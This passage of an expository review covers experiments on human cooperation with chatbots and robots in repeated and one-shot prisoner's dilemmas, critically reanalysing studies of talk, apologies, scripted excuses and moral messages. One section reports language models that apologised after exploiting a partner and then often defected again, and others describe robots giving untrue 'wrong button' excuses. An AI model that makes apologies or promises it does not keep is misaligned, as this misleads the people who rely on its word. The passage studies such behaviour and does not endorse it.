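The last figure was similar for human and AI partners. Participants were also more likely to commit and cooperate with a cooperative AI than with uncooperative partners. All of the partners could communicate, so neither Ng's experiment nor Wang and colleagues' can show how much of the cooperation was due to talk.

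Fewer than a quarter of Ng's participants broke their promise, while the Chinese students broke 68% of their agreements with an agent that always kept its own. The experiments differ in many ways, including the participants and the kind of AI, but the most obvious difference is that Ng's participants faced the same partner for six trials. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56% of choices when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when their partners changed. Facing the same partner again gives people a selfish reason to keep an agreement, and Anwar and Georgalos found no shortfall in cooperation with their chatbot in a repeated game once players could talk.

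This makes it less likely that a machine has to break promises to earn cooperation. Ng's cooperative AI kept its commitments and still won cooperation, as did the bots in Jiang and colleagues' game, where selectors came to prefer partners that returned what they had promised. In both games, people who let the machine down could lose something later as a result. The cooperative agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment was just as reliable, but the students who exploited it risked no such loss.

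## Free conversation with a chatbot in repeated games

When partners meet again, a broken promise can have consequences. Anwar and Georgalos studied this with a chatbot that could discuss a repeated prisoner's dilemma in ordinary language. It ran on GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model from December 2025. In the October 2026 version of their paper, which covers 234 participants in four treatments, they conclude that the machine penalty disappears once people can talk to the machine. Their conclusion was much less optimistic in the March 2026 version, which had only the two treatments with a talking chatbot.

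### The four treatments

Each participant played seven games. As in the first worked example, the payoffs were 30, 0, 37 and 17 points and there was an 80% chance of another round, so the threshold was 27%. The researchers drew one game at random and paid participants 8 pence for each point they earned in it. For a five-round game, this came to £12 each if both players always cooperated and £6.80 each if both always defected.

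The researchers told participants in the instructions when their partner was an AI chatbot. They reset the chatbot before each game so it remembered nothing from earlier games, just as human players in such experiments meet a new partner each time. Within a game, it remembered the conversation and the previous moves.

One group played the chatbot without chatting. A second could chat with it for three minutes before the first round, and a third for two minutes before every round. In the fourth group, people played each other and could chat for 40 seconds before every round. The table shows how often participants cooperated and how often both partners did.

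| Partner and chat | University | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation, first rounds | Cooperation, last three games | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, none | Birmingham | 49% | 58% | 55% | 45% |
| Chatbot, once before play | Lancaster | 84% | 92% | 84% | 81% |
| Chatbot, every round | Lancaster | 85% | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| Human, every round | Birmingham | 76% | 83% | 80% | 69% |

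A single conversation raised cooperation with the chatbot by 35 points (95% interval 26 to 45). The effect was smaller in the last three games, at 29 points, because people who played the silent chatbot slowly learned to cooperate with it.

Cooperating with the talking chatbot was also safer. With chat before every round, the share of rounds in which the participant cooperated but the partner did not was about 2% with the chatbot and 7% with a human. These shares are the participants' own cooperation rate minus the mutual cooperation rate.

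The silent and talking chatbots played at different universities, so the 35-point difference between them may partly reflect differences between the students. Only the comparison between one chat and many took place within a single laboratory. Groups of students can differ widely. Human pairs who chatted before every round cooperated in 76% of choices in Birmingham and in 90% in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment in Konstanz, which had the same basic payoffs. A difference of that size could explain part of the 35 points, though probably not most, and could easily account for the whole 8-point difference between the chatbot and the human partners.

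### Estimating strategies from choices

Someone who cooperates in every round may be willing to do so whatever happens, or may be ready to retaliate against a defection that never comes. To tell such players apart, Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies people were using. The method starts from a list of candidate strategies and assumes that each person follows one of them, with occasional errors. If a person's choices match a strategy in m rounds and depart from it in n, and the error rate is e, the choices have this probability under that strategy:

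(1 − e)ᵐ × eⁿ

The researchers then look for the error rate and the mix of strategies in the population that make the full set of everyone's choices most probable.

Suppose a partner defects only in the second of five rounds, and the player defects only in the third. With an error rate of 5%, the candidates compare as follows (C is cooperation and D is defection).

| Strategy | Predicted choices | Matches | Probability of the player's choices |
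|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C C D C C | 5 | 77% |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 4 | 4% |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D | 3 | 0.2% |
| Always defect | D D D D D | 1 | under 0.001% |

Tit for tat clearly fits best here, but only because the partner defected once. If the player and partner had both cooperated throughout, tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation would all have predicted the same five choices, and this method could not have been used to distinguish them.

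Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had participants state their strategies. Most of these were always defecting, tit for tat or grim trigger. They could recover the stated strategies fairly well from the round-by-round choices, though only under certain conditions. The method also requires the researcher to guess the right list of candidate strategies beforehand.

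Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of the people who played the silent chatbot always defected, and that this share fell to about zero with chat. This is the clearest result in their estimates. It is credible because someone who always defects behaves differently from every other type, and 42% of first-round choices with the silent chatbot were defections. It also matches what Dvorak and Fehrler found between people.

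With chat before every round, Anwar and Georgalos found that the most common strategy was tit for tat against a human and unconditional cooperation against the chatbot. They take this to mean that the partner's identity changes how people play. But the chatbot cooperated in the first round of nearly every game and rarely defected before its partner did, while people in human pairs defected in 17% of first rounds. Participants with a human partner therefore had many more chances to show that they would retaliate. A person willing to retaliate against anyone would often appear to play tit for tat with a human and to cooperate unconditionally with the chatbot. Anwar and Georgalos accept that high cooperation limits how sharply they can separate the two strategies.

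### What people and the chatbot wrote

To sort the messages, Anwar and Georgalos wrote a codebook and turned it into a program that matches words and phrases. They developed the program on half of a hand-coded sample of 200 chats and tested it on the other half. In the test half, the program agreed with the final human labels for stated strategies in 87% of cases, while the two human coders had agreed with each other in 77%. The table gives the share of chats in which each speaker's text included each kind of statement.

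| Statement | Chatbot, one chat | Person to chatbot, one chat | Chatbot, every round | Person to chatbot, every round | Person to person, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about own choice | 98% | 39% | 99% | 27% | 45% |
| Threat to punish defection | 95% | 11% | 64% | 2% | 0% |
| Rule for the whole game | 98% | 21% | 80% | 3% | 3% |
| Question about strategy | 5% | 34% | 2% | 30% | 17% |
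| Reasoning about payoffs | 78% | 32% | 68% | 14% | 5% |
| Social remark | 9% | 18% | 6% | 19% | 9% |

The chatbot nearly always explained how it would play. Its usual rule was tit for tat, which it stated in about half of its chats. People asked about its strategy but rarely described one of their own, and human pairs hardly ever discussed rules. Unlike participants with a human partner, those with the chatbot therefore received an explicit offer and were told the penalty for breaking it. The earlier program S# also announced deals, using stock phrases.

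The chatbot also mostly did what it had announced. In the treatment with one opening chat, speakers who announced that they would play tit for tat followed it in 96% of that game's rounds. This figure covers both people and the chatbot, but the chatbot made 250 of the 268 announcements.

Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. The finding about threats mostly describes the chatbot. It comes from 108 cases in the treatment with chat before every round, in which a speaker made a threat and the other player had defected in the previous round. The speaker defected in 54 of them. People made only 14 of the 558 threats in that treatment, so at least 94 of the 108 cases were threats by the chatbot, which carried out between 43% and 57% of its threats in these cases. Human pairs made no threats, and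 the single opening chat came before anybody had defected, so neither adds any cases.

Some of the threats counted as empty may not have been. After a defection, the chatbot might propose a return to cooperation and warn that it would punish the next defection. If it then cooperated, its warning would count as an empty threat, even though it applied only to future defections.

In human pairs, people cooperated after 85% of the 421 chats in which they had promised something. In the chatbot treatment with one opening chat, people cooperated in the first round after at least 83% of their 190 promises, judging by the published counts. Students in Wang and colleagues' one-shot games kept a far smaller share of their agreements. These results do not show that people felt bound by their promises to the chatbot, because keeping them was usually also the more profitable choice in this game.

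### One chat or many

Chatting before every round, rather than only before the first, added 0.6 points to cooperation with the chatbot (p = 0.89). Anwar and Georgalos find that it added about 11 points for human pairs in the Konstanz data. They attribute the difference to people using later chats to renegotiate after someone defects, whereas a chatbot that starts by cooperating and rarely defects first leaves little to renegotiate.

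The messages support only part of this account. When cooperation with the chatbot broke down, the chatbot often proposed a way to restore it, typically by announcing that it would defect in the current round and return to cooperation if the participant cooperated. About a fifth of its texts in the every-round treatment contained such an offer. People seldom wrote one, and the program found none in the 932 texts from the human pairs in Birmingham. If later chats help human pairs by letting them repair a breakdown, some of the human pairs' texts should contain an apology or an offer to start again. The program may have missed informal ones, but it agreed well with the human coders on this category.

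The 11-point benefit among humans also shrinks with experience. In the March version's Konstanz figures, chatting before every round instead of only at the start raised cooperation from 60% to 74% in the first three games, but only from 94% to 99% in the last three. Repeated talk seems to have helped mainly while people were still learning the game. People playing with the chatbot had little to learn, because it explained the game and its own strategy at the start.

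A designer who wants people to cooperate with a chatbot in a game like this one therefore gains little by letting them talk throughout. However, signals in Lancaster were always accurate, so the result may not carry over to games in which players can misread each other's choices. Dvorak and Fehrler found repeated talk most useful in those games.

### Whether the machine penalty disappears

When people chatted with their partner before every round, they cooperated in 85% of choices with the chatbot and 76% with a human, a difference of about 8 points in the chatbot's favor (p = 0.051). Anwar and Georgalos conclude that with communication the machine penalty "disappears". However, no human pairs played without chat, so their design cannot show that there was a penalty to begin with. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate whether chat increases cooperation more with one kind of partner than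 with the other.

Their case for an original penalty is that many people defected against a silent chatbot that opened with cooperation. Karpus and colleagues call this exploitation, but it shows a penalty for machines only if people do it less often to other people. Silent human pairs in Konstanz cooperated in 26% of choices, against 49% with the silent chatbot in Birmingham. The 23-point difference should not be read as a machine bonus, because random errors in the Konstanz game made cooperation riskier, so lower cooperation was to be expected. Under other payoffs, people who kept the same partner cooperated in 41% of choices in one experiment and 56% in another. The cooperation rate of silent human pairs in Birmingham might therefore have been above or below 49%.

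Experiments with human pairs can at least show how much talk usually adds to cooperation. Andres (2023), in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had 132 students in Potsdam play five repeated games without errors, with or without a one-minute chat before each. The games came in two versions, which differed in how much a cooperator lost when the partner defected. With the small loss, cooperating is the better choice if the chance of a reciprocating partner exceeds about 33%, while with the large loss that chance must exceed 80%.

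Anwar and Georgalos report that chat raised cooperation by 48 and 57 percentage points in Andres's two versions. In Konstanz, one opening chat raised it by 53 points. All three increases are larger than the 35 points with the chatbot, but people already cooperated with the silent chatbot in about half of their choices, which left less room for improvement. Measured as a share of the gap to full cooperation, the opening chat closed 69% with the chatbot and 71% between people in Konstanz. Whether talk helps more between people than with a chatbot therefore depends on the measure, and the evidence comes from different games in different countries.

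Andres also asked people, in the first and last games, how likely they thought their partner was to cooperate. Chat raised these estimates to well above 50%, but not to 100%. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask this, so they cannot say whether people trusted the chatbot more than a human or simply found its offer clearer. They suggest asking this next.

Several features of the experiment could have produced the chatbot's 8-point advantage. The human pairs played in Birmingham and had 40 seconds to chat, while people had two minutes with the chatbot, partly to allow for its delays in replying. Less time may have meant fewer firm agreements. In Konstanz, however, pairs reached 90% with 40-second chats, although they had two minutes to chat before the first round.

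The chatbot also cooperated more reliably than the average student, which gave people more reason to cooperate with it. This could hide a reluctance to cooperate with machines as such, as it did with Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' silent bot. Separating the two effects would require human partners who play like the chatbot, or people who wrongly believe that the chatbot is human.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0 to 17 points in the chatbot's favour. In the last three games the advantage is 3 points, and the interval runs from 13 points in the chatbot's favour to 7 points in the human partner's favour. Both intervals treat the participants as independent, but in human pairs each partner's choices affect the other's, so the true uncertainty is greater.

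Anwar and Georgalos describe in detail how they paid the participants but do not say who, if anyone, received the chatbot's points. Going by von Schenk and colleagues' findings, that omission should have reduced cooperation with the chatbot, so it can't explain the 85% cooperation rate. Participants earned more by cooperating whether or not anyone received the chatbot's points, so they may have cooperated only for their own earnings, without regard for the machine.

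### The March version and its human data

In March, Anwar and Georgalos had the two Lancaster treatments but no human pairs of their own, so they used Dvorak and Fehrler's data as the human benchmark. For each version, the table shows cooperation with a human minus cooperation with the chatbot.

| Version and chat | Games | Human | Chatbot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, one opening chat | All | 77% | 81% | −4 |
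| March, one opening chat | Last three | 94% | 83% | 11 |
| March, every round | All | 87% | 83% | 4 |
| March, every round | Last three | 99% | 82% | 17 |
| October, every round | All | 76% | 85% | −8 |
| October, every round | Last three | 80% | 83% | −3 |

The March conclusion was based on the late games, in which cooperation with the chatbot levelled off at about 82% while human pairs approached 100%. Anwar and Georgalos inferred that talking with a machine lets people coordinate but does not build the trust that leads human pairs to cooperate almost fully, and they discussed how designers might close the gap. They also wrote that overall cooperation was higher with the chatbot under both kinds of chat, but their figures show it was lower with the chatbot when chat took place before every round.

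The chatbot's results hardly changed between the versions, but the human benchmark for the last three games fell from 99% in Konstanz to 80% in Birmingham. This turned a machine penalty of 17 points into a small advantage. Neither benchmark is clearly the right one. The Birmingham pairs are a better comparison in one respect, because they played the same error-free game as the chatbot's partners. But the random errors in Konstanz should have made cooperation harder, which makes the 99% there more impressive, and the 80% in Birmingham may be unusually low for people who can talk before every round.

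The account of strategies also changed between March and October. The March estimates for the last three games with chat before every round classed 71% of the human pairs in Konstanz as unconditional cooperators, while people playing the chatbot were spread across several strategies. With one opening chat, grim trigger was the most common strategy against the chatbot, and Anwar and Georgalos wrote that people approached it with a "defensive mindset". In the October account, people cooperated unconditionally with the chatbot and reciprocated with other humans.

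The March paper also found that conversations with the chatbot were more businesslike and less social than those between people. In October, people made social remarks in 19% of every-round chats with the chatbot and 9% of those with each other. The method of sorting messages had also changed, from two language models to the codebook program. Findings that reverse when the comparison group changes are weak evidence about how people regard machines. The effect of talking to the chatbot at all and the absence of a timing effect are more reliable because they do not depend on the human data.

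### Why one-shot and repeated games differ

In the one-shot games of the previous section, people in Niszczota and colleagues' experiment still cooperated less with machines than with humans after conversation, and students in Wang and colleagues' study exploited a chatbot persona that always kept its word. These results are compatible with the absence of such a penalty in Lancaster because exploiting a partner has different consequences in one-shot and repeated games. In a one-shot game, people with no qualms about letting a machine down lose nothing by exploiting it, and its promise to cooperate only makes defecting safer.

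In the repeated game, whether a participant gains by defecting depends on whether the machine retaliates. Against a chatbot that plays tit for tat, a single defection gains 7 points immediately. If there is a next round, the chatbot defects in it, and a participant who has returned to cooperation gets 0 points instead of 30. The chance of a next round is 80%, so the expected loss is 24 points, and the defection leaves the participant with an expected net loss of 17. Against a machine that always cooperated, a participant could gain the 7 points in every round with no later loss.

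The chatbot in Lancaster did retaliate. According to estimates in the March version, its play after one opening chat was 47% tit for tat, 43% grim trigger and only 5% unconditional cooperation. With chat before every round it was more lenient, at 66% tit for tat, no grim trigger and 23% unconditional cooperation. This fits the finding that it carried out only about half of its threats in that treatment, perhaps because people could persuade it not to.

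Punishing half of all defections is only just enough to make constant defection earn less than cooperation. Suppose the chatbot cooperates in the first round and punishes each defection in the following round with probability p. A participant who always defects expects 37 points in the first round and 37 − 20p in each later round. The game lasts five rounds on average, so the expected total is 185 − 80p, compared with 150 for always cooperating. Constant defection earns more if p is below 44%, and at 50% it earns 145. Participants did not have these numbers, but the chatbot had told them it would retaliate, and many acted as if they believed it.

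Repetition without talk does not seem to be enough to make people cooperate with machines as much as with humans. In another experiment by Niszczota and colleagues, 100 people played thirty rounds against a human, a simple bot and a language model, and cooperation with the language model was again about 10 to 15 points lower than with a human. The chance to retaliate does little to raise cooperation with a machine that never retaliates, like Harrell and Traeger's always-cooperating bot, or with one whose partner doesn't know it will retaliate.

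In other repeated games, people seem to respond to a machine's strategy when it affects their earnings. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) replaced human opponents with learning algorithms, some that imitated people and others that maximised profit. Cooperation varied with the opponent's type and strategy, and the theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's choices better when the algorithm maximised profit.

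Anwar and Georgalos used one model and one prompt, so they could not vary how readily the chatbot punished defection. Testing a chatbot that made the same promises but never retaliated would show whether people cooperate in repeated games because they agreed to or because the chatbot can retaliate. The one-shot results suggest that many people would start to defect once they noticed that it never did.

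## Remarks made by a partner after a bad round

When cooperation broke down in the Lancaster experiment, the chatbot often proposed a way to restore it. But it had also explained its strategy before play began, so the effect of the later offers can't be separated from the effect of that explanation. Two economists in Milan tested talk after a bad round on its own. In their experiment, human and robot partners discussed the game only after a round had ended badly, and only through verbal reactions, which are remarks about a round already played, such as apologies or reproaches. The experiment included both kinds of partner with and without talk, so it can measure the gap in cooperation between them in each condition.

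### How the experiment worked

Maggioni and Rossignoli (2021), in *If it Looks like a Human and Speaks like a Human*, had students at the Università Cattolica play one round online with an unknown partner, who could be human or artificial. Each player had 3 euros and could either keep them or give them up so that the partner received 6. Two cooperators earned 6 euros each and two defectors 3 each, while a lone defector earned 9 and the cooperator nothing.

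The students learned the result of the online round only when they came to the laboratory, about a week later on average. There they met their partner, who was either a doctoral student trained for the role or NAO, the small humanoid robot that Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues had also used. The partner greeted the student and gave a name, and a screen showed the result. If both had cooperated, the partner made no remark. Otherwise a random draw with even odds decided whether the partner commented before a second round, and the comment depended on the result.

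| Online round | Remark | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Student cooperated, partner defected | Apology | "I meant to press C to cooperate", then a claim to have pressed N by mistake, then "I am really sorry! I will be more careful next time" |
| Student defected, partner cooperated | Reproach | "I am really upset", then a reminder that both could have earned 6 euros, then "you exploited my goodwill and I got nothing" |
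| Both defected | Disappointment | "What a pity!", then the same reminder, then "Why not cooperate in the next round?" |

The apology's excuse, that the partner had pressed the wrong key, was untrue. The researchers had set the partners to cooperate in half of the online rounds, to match the average in earlier Italian experiments. The apology also hints that the partner will cooperate next time, and the expression of disappointment openly proposes cooperation. Both are therefore partly strategy signals, while the reproach refers only to what has already happened.

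A selfish student had no reason to respond to any of the remarks, because defecting earned 3 euros more whatever the partner did. There was only a 15% chance of a third round after the second, so even a partner certain to retaliate would have cost a defector 0.15 × 6 = 0.90 euros on average.

### The four cells

Of the 541 students who came to the laboratory, 198 had reached mutual cooperation online. The analysis covers the 305 others who went on to a second round. The table shows how many of them cooperated in that round.

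| Partner | No remark | Remark | Added by the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | 56% (43 of 77) | 74% (56 of 76) | 18 points |
| Robot | 38% (27 of 71) | 63% (51 of 81) | 25 points |
| Gap | 18 points | 11 points | |

The remark clearly raised cooperation with both partners. Both had already greeted the student in every condition, so the increase with the robot doesn't come simply from hearing it speak. Both increases were also larger than the 11 points that messages about past choices added in Arechar and colleagues' high-return game, perhaps because the Milan partners spoke aloud in the same room.

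The interaction effect is therefore 7 points. Its 95% interval, calculated from the counts, runs from about −14 to 29 points. The remark might have closed the 18-point gap entirely, left it unchanged or widened it by as much as 14 points.

Maggioni and Rossignoli's main model gives an interaction effect closer to zero, at 0.03 with a standard error of 0.12, or 3 percentage points give or take 24. The estimate is lower partly because the model works in odds. The remark multiplied the odds of cooperation by 2.8 with the robot and by 2.2 with the doctoral student, a smaller contrast than between the increases of 25 and 18 points. The model also adjusts for the day of the experiment, the year and the order of the instructions. A version that works directly in percentages gives 4 points, with nearly the same uncertainty.

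The experiment was too small to be conclusive. If the remark had truly closed the whole gap, a study of this size would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting the interaction effect. An 80% chance would have required about 900 students. The researchers had planned to collect more data, but the pandemic stopped laboratory sessions in 2020 and 2021.

### Whether the remark eliminated the difference

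Maggioni and Rossignoli write that the remark "eliminates any previous differential cooperative attitudes" towards humans and robots. They base this on the gap being significant among students who heard no remark (p is about 0.03) but not among those who did (p is about 0.15). However, the gap in the second group is still 11 points, with an interval from about −4 to 25 points.

The study's own analysis also gives two results for students who heard a remark. In one model, the robot's disadvantage is 11 points and not significant. In another, which adjusts for what each student had chosen online, it is 17 points and significant (p is just under 0.05). The corresponding figure without a remark is 18 points, so in the second model the remark barely changed the gap.

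The second model is more convincing because it corrects for a chance difference between the groups, which is that the talking robot's partners were more cooperative from the start. Among students who heard a remark, 74% of the robot's partners had cooperated online, compared with 64% of the doctoral students' partners. They chose online before knowing who or what their partner was, so this difference cannot be a reaction to the robot. Students who had cooperated online were about 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate again, which made the robot's remark look more effective than it was. The corrected estimate is also imprecise. In percentages instead of odds, the robot's remaining disadvantage is 14 points and narrowly misses significance.

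The paper's main finding was that the remark worked equally well with human and robot partners. An equal effect would preserve the gap in cooperation between them, so this finding also conflicts with the claim that the remark eliminated the gap. The abstract of the published version, Maggioni and Rossignoli (2023), keeps to the finding of equal effects and reports that students were more likely to cooperate with humans than with robots.

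### Which remark, and why it worked

The result is mostly about apologies, because 207 of the 305 students had cooperated online with a partner who defected. Another 53 had defected against a cooperator, and 45 had been in pairs where both defected. About half of each group heard a remark, and only a dozen or so students heard the robot's reproach and about nine its disappointment. Cooperation was higher after all three kinds of remark, but Maggioni and Rossignoli accept that the groups are too small to compare. Even with larger groups, it would be hard to separate the effect of a remark from that of the situation that prompted it, since a student who has just lost 3 euros to a partner is in a different position from a student who has just taken 3 euros.

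Maggioni and Rossignoli offer two explanations for the remark's effect, which their design cannot separate. A robot that comments sensibly on the game may seem more human and so deserve the treatment people give one another. Or the remark may remind people that cooperating is the decent thing to do, which is why the researchers suggest having an announcer speak instead of the partner. The remark had the same effect with human and robot partners, which fits the second explanation better because a human partner already seems human.

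Before the experiment, students answered a question about how robots behave. Some thought that robots adapt to the person they deal with, and most of the others thought that robots carry out a fixed list of commands. The robot's remark raised cooperation by about 13 points among students who thought robots adapt and by about 30 points among the others. If the remark worked by making the robot seem responsive, it might have been expected to have at least as large an effect on the first group. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and the first group may have had less room to change because they cooperated somewhat more with a robot that made no remark.

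The robot followed a script that an operator in the next room started by pressing a button, so it could not have answered a student who asked why it had pressed the wrong key. One advantage of the script is that the doctoral student and the robot used the same words. The researchers analysed only one decision after the remark, so the study gives little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

Because the pairs that had cooperated heard no remarks, the study also didn't test praise after a good round. The published totals imply that 79% of the students in these pairs cooperated again. The doctoral student's remark therefore brought cooperation after a bad round close to that level, while the robot's left it well below. But the comparison is rough, because everyone in the successful pairs had already chosen to cooperate once.

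### Accidents and intentions

The excuse of a slip of the finger may have mattered as much as the apology. Fischbacher and Utikal (2010) found that, between people, apologising for a clearly intentional offence strongly increases punishment compared with staying silent. Blaming a slip presents the betrayal as an accident, and the Milan experiment did not test an apology without that excuse.

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, tested the excuse with the same type of robot. Eighty-two people competed against NAO at shooting asteroids on a tablet. The robot promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the participant's spaceship, and then used it. It immediately either said that it had hit the wrong button or exclaimed "Yes! You're immobilized!", and after the round it either apologised or denied having done it. In the next round the participant received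 a power-up and could freeze the robot in return. Doing so earned about 58 points on average, compared with 90 for the alternative, so the main reason to do it was revenge.

| Robot's account | Participants who froze the robot at the first chance |
|---|---|
| Accident, with an apology | 14% |
| Accident, with a denial | 29% |
| Deliberate, with an apology | 30% |
| Deliberate, with a denial | 60% |

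Each group had only 20 or 21 people. Participants retaliated more after a gleeful reaction followed by a denial than after the other accounts, though the comparison with a deliberate act and an apology narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). The differences among the other three accounts could be due to chance. By the participants' later power-ups, the robot's account of its motive had no detectable effect. Sebo and colleagues did not test a silent robot or a human opponent, so their experiment can't show whether an apology works better than saying nothing, or whether people respond differently to a robot than to a person.

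People could let the robot off without believing it. Even after the accidental version with an apology, participants' average agreement that the robot had lied to them was 5 out of 7, perhaps because it had broken its promise. Participants' own promises also seem to have influenced them. Of the 20 who felt that they had promised the robot not to freeze it, 90% never did, compared with 52% of the rest. Some of this difference must reflect the kind of person who makes a promise to a robot, but these participants evidently still felt bound by their promise after the robot had broken its own.

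An apology is worth less if the partner then defects again. In *The Importance of Being Consistent*, Rossignoli, Manzi and colleagues (2024) had people play the prisoner's dilemma with another person or a humanoid robot, and compared partners whose next move matched their remark with those whose move did not. People attributed more of a mind to the robot when it was consistent, but consistency made no difference for human partners. When the robot apologised and then defected, people rated it higher on the part of the scale about knowing and thinking. A broken apology may therefore make a machine seem cleverer, much as agents that broke more promises seemed slightly more intelligent to Wang and colleagues' students. These ratings of the robot's mind do not show whether people would cooperate with it again.

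### Reactions in tone and expression

Robots can also react emotionally to a round without adding any information about it. In *The Emotional Dilemma* (Becker, Rueda and colleagues, 2023), 41 people in Hamburg played 16 rounds with a humanoid robot called NICO, which returned the coins they entrusted to it in every round but the eighth. After each of the participant's choices, a neutral version of the robot simply described the choice, for example "You gave the coins back". An emotional version added "Hooray!" with a happy face and gesture when the participant returned the coins, or "Owww" with a sad face when the participant kept them. Participants cooperated in 82% of choices with the neutral robot and 71% with the emotional one, which also made them more anxious.

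The reported p-value of 0.001 overstates the evidence because it corresponds to a test that treats 656 choices by 41 people as independent. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that more emotional speech brings more cooperation. It doesn't contradict the Milan result either, since both robots spoke after every round and differed only in how emotionally they spoke. After defecting, each robot admitted, "Perhaps I tried too hard to maximize my coins". Participants then entrusted fewer coins but went on cooperating about as often. Becker and colleagues could not tell whether the admission helped, because they did not test a robot that kept quiet.

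In *People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots are unaffected by robots' negative emotional displays*, Hsieh and Cross (2022) had 60 people play prisoner's dilemmas with a small robot that showed no emotion, then with an angry one and a sad one. The displays did not change cooperation in the way the researchers had predicted before collecting data. People who had cooperated more with the expressionless robot also cooperated more with the others. Those who correctly recognised the anger and sadness tended to cooperate less.

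The best evidence that a reaction can narrow the gap comes from a much larger experiment without words. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) had 945 people in the United States and Japan play 20 rounds with a partner they believed to be a human or a machine. The partner was always the same script, which defected first and then copied the participant's last move. It had a virtual face that was typical of one of the two countries and reacted to each result. A cooperative face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after the partner exploited the participant, while a competitive face showed the reverse.

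When the face came from the other country, people cooperated in 41% of choices with supposed humans and 34% with machines. The gap was significant when the face was neutral or competitive but not when it was cooperative. De Melo and Terada also tested whether the gap depended on the expressions, and it did (p = 0.032). That is stronger support than Maggioni and Rossignoli have, although the test doesn't establish that the gap with cooperative faces was zero. When the face came from the participant's own country, there was no gap. Expressions also affected cooperation in general, with rates of about 45% for cooperative faces and 29% for competitive ones, which suggests that a machine's visible pleasure at a partner's loss can reduce cooperation.

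### Apologies that language models write

The Milan robot's remarks were scripted, but a chatbot writes its own and then chooses its next move. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) examined how well a model's remarks match that move. Each model played the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The researchers told a model how a round had ended and asked whether it wanted to apologise. They then showed both players the messages and asked for their next choices. The table covers rounds in which a model defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

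| Model | Apologiser cooperated next | Exploited partner cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a very reliable sign of cooperation, but Mistral cooperated only about half the time after apologising. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often when it had apologised (49%) than when it had not (94%). It also apologised after being exploited, when it had nothing to apologise for. In the version where the models had no information about earlier rounds, all 30 of these cases ended in mutual defection, although both players had apologised.

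Exploited partners were often right to be wary of Mistral and wrong to be wary of Gemini. They had no record from which to learn the difference, and neither does a person who meets an unfamiliar chatbot once. In a second experiment, the apologising model could also take over some of its partner's penalty, so the apology was no longer cheap talk. Mutual cooperation followed when GPT-5.5 and Gemini did this after exploiting a partner, but not when Claude and Mistral did. The models chose for themselves when to apologise and take over a penalty, so these figures show how well an apology predicts the next move, not what it causes. Nobody has yet tested these self-written apologies on people in the four-cell design used in Milan.

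## Norm statements and outside voices

The remark that raised cooperation in Milan may have worked simply by reminding students that cooperating is the decent thing to do. In that case it did not have to come from the partner or include an apology.

A norm statement is a message about what people ought to do or usually do. "People should cooperate in this game" states a duty, and "most people cooperate in this game" reports a habit. People can have a duty that few of them act on, or a habit that none of them approve of. Neither statement is a promise, because the speaker commits to nothing. An outside voice, meaning a speaker who is not a player, can therefore make either statement but cannot promise a move.

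Telling people how others usually behave mainly changes what they expect others to do, so it can discourage cooperation if others rarely cooperate. Speakers can also report opinions, for example that most people think one should cooperate. With machine partners, this message is often more encouraging, because people treat machines worse than they think they should.

### Why a reminder may not be enough

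On Bicchieri's account, people follow a social norm when four things are true:

- They know the rule and see that it applies to the situation.
- They think it covers the partner they are dealing with.
- They expect enough other people to follow it.
- They think that others want them to follow it, and may disapprove if they don't.

A bare reminder that people should cooperate only makes them aware of the rule. Someone who doesn't think the rule covers robots, or who expects everyone else to defect, can agree with the reminder and still defect. Expecting a partner to cooperate isn't enough either, since the students in Wang and colleagues' study broke most of their agreements with the agent they trusted most. If this argument is right, a reminder should have a weak or brief effect, especially with machines.

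The argument assumes that a reminder leaves people's expectations of each other unchanged. Experiments with human players cast doubt on that assumption.

### Moral messages between people

Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014), in *Do the Right Thing*, tested moral messages on 320 students at Berkeley. The students played 20 rounds of a public goods game in pairs, with a new partner each round from the same group of eight. Each student had 10 points a round, and every point in the pot returned 0.7 to each player. After round 10, the computer showed everyone in a group the same message, picked at random from five. The students knew the choice was random, so they could not read the message as a comment on how their group had played.

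One message used the golden rule, defining moral actions as those that treat others the way you would like them to treat you. A second, utilitarian message defined them as those that maximise everyone's total payoff. A third suggested contributing everything but gave no moral reason, and a fourth explained that game theory assumes selfish players. Each of these four also stated the contribution that followed from it, which was 0 for the game theory message and 10 for the others. The fifth message was blank.

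| Message | Change in contribution from round 10 to round 11 | Change from rounds 1–10 to rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | +0.54 | −0.82 |
| Game theory | −0.09 | −1.08 |
| Plain suggestion | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| Utilitarian rule | +2.50 | +0.37 |
| Golden rule | +3.27 | +0.01 |

Contributions had been falling before the message, as they usually do in these games. The golden rule raised them from 1.11 points to 4.38, which was still less than half of what the students could give. A plain suggestion produced more than half of that immediate increase, so part of the effect came from naming an amount or from a wish to please the experimenters. The moral reason mattered more over time, with both moral messages doing better than the suggestion across the last ten rounds (p = 0.036 for the golden rule and 0.007 for the utilitarian rule).

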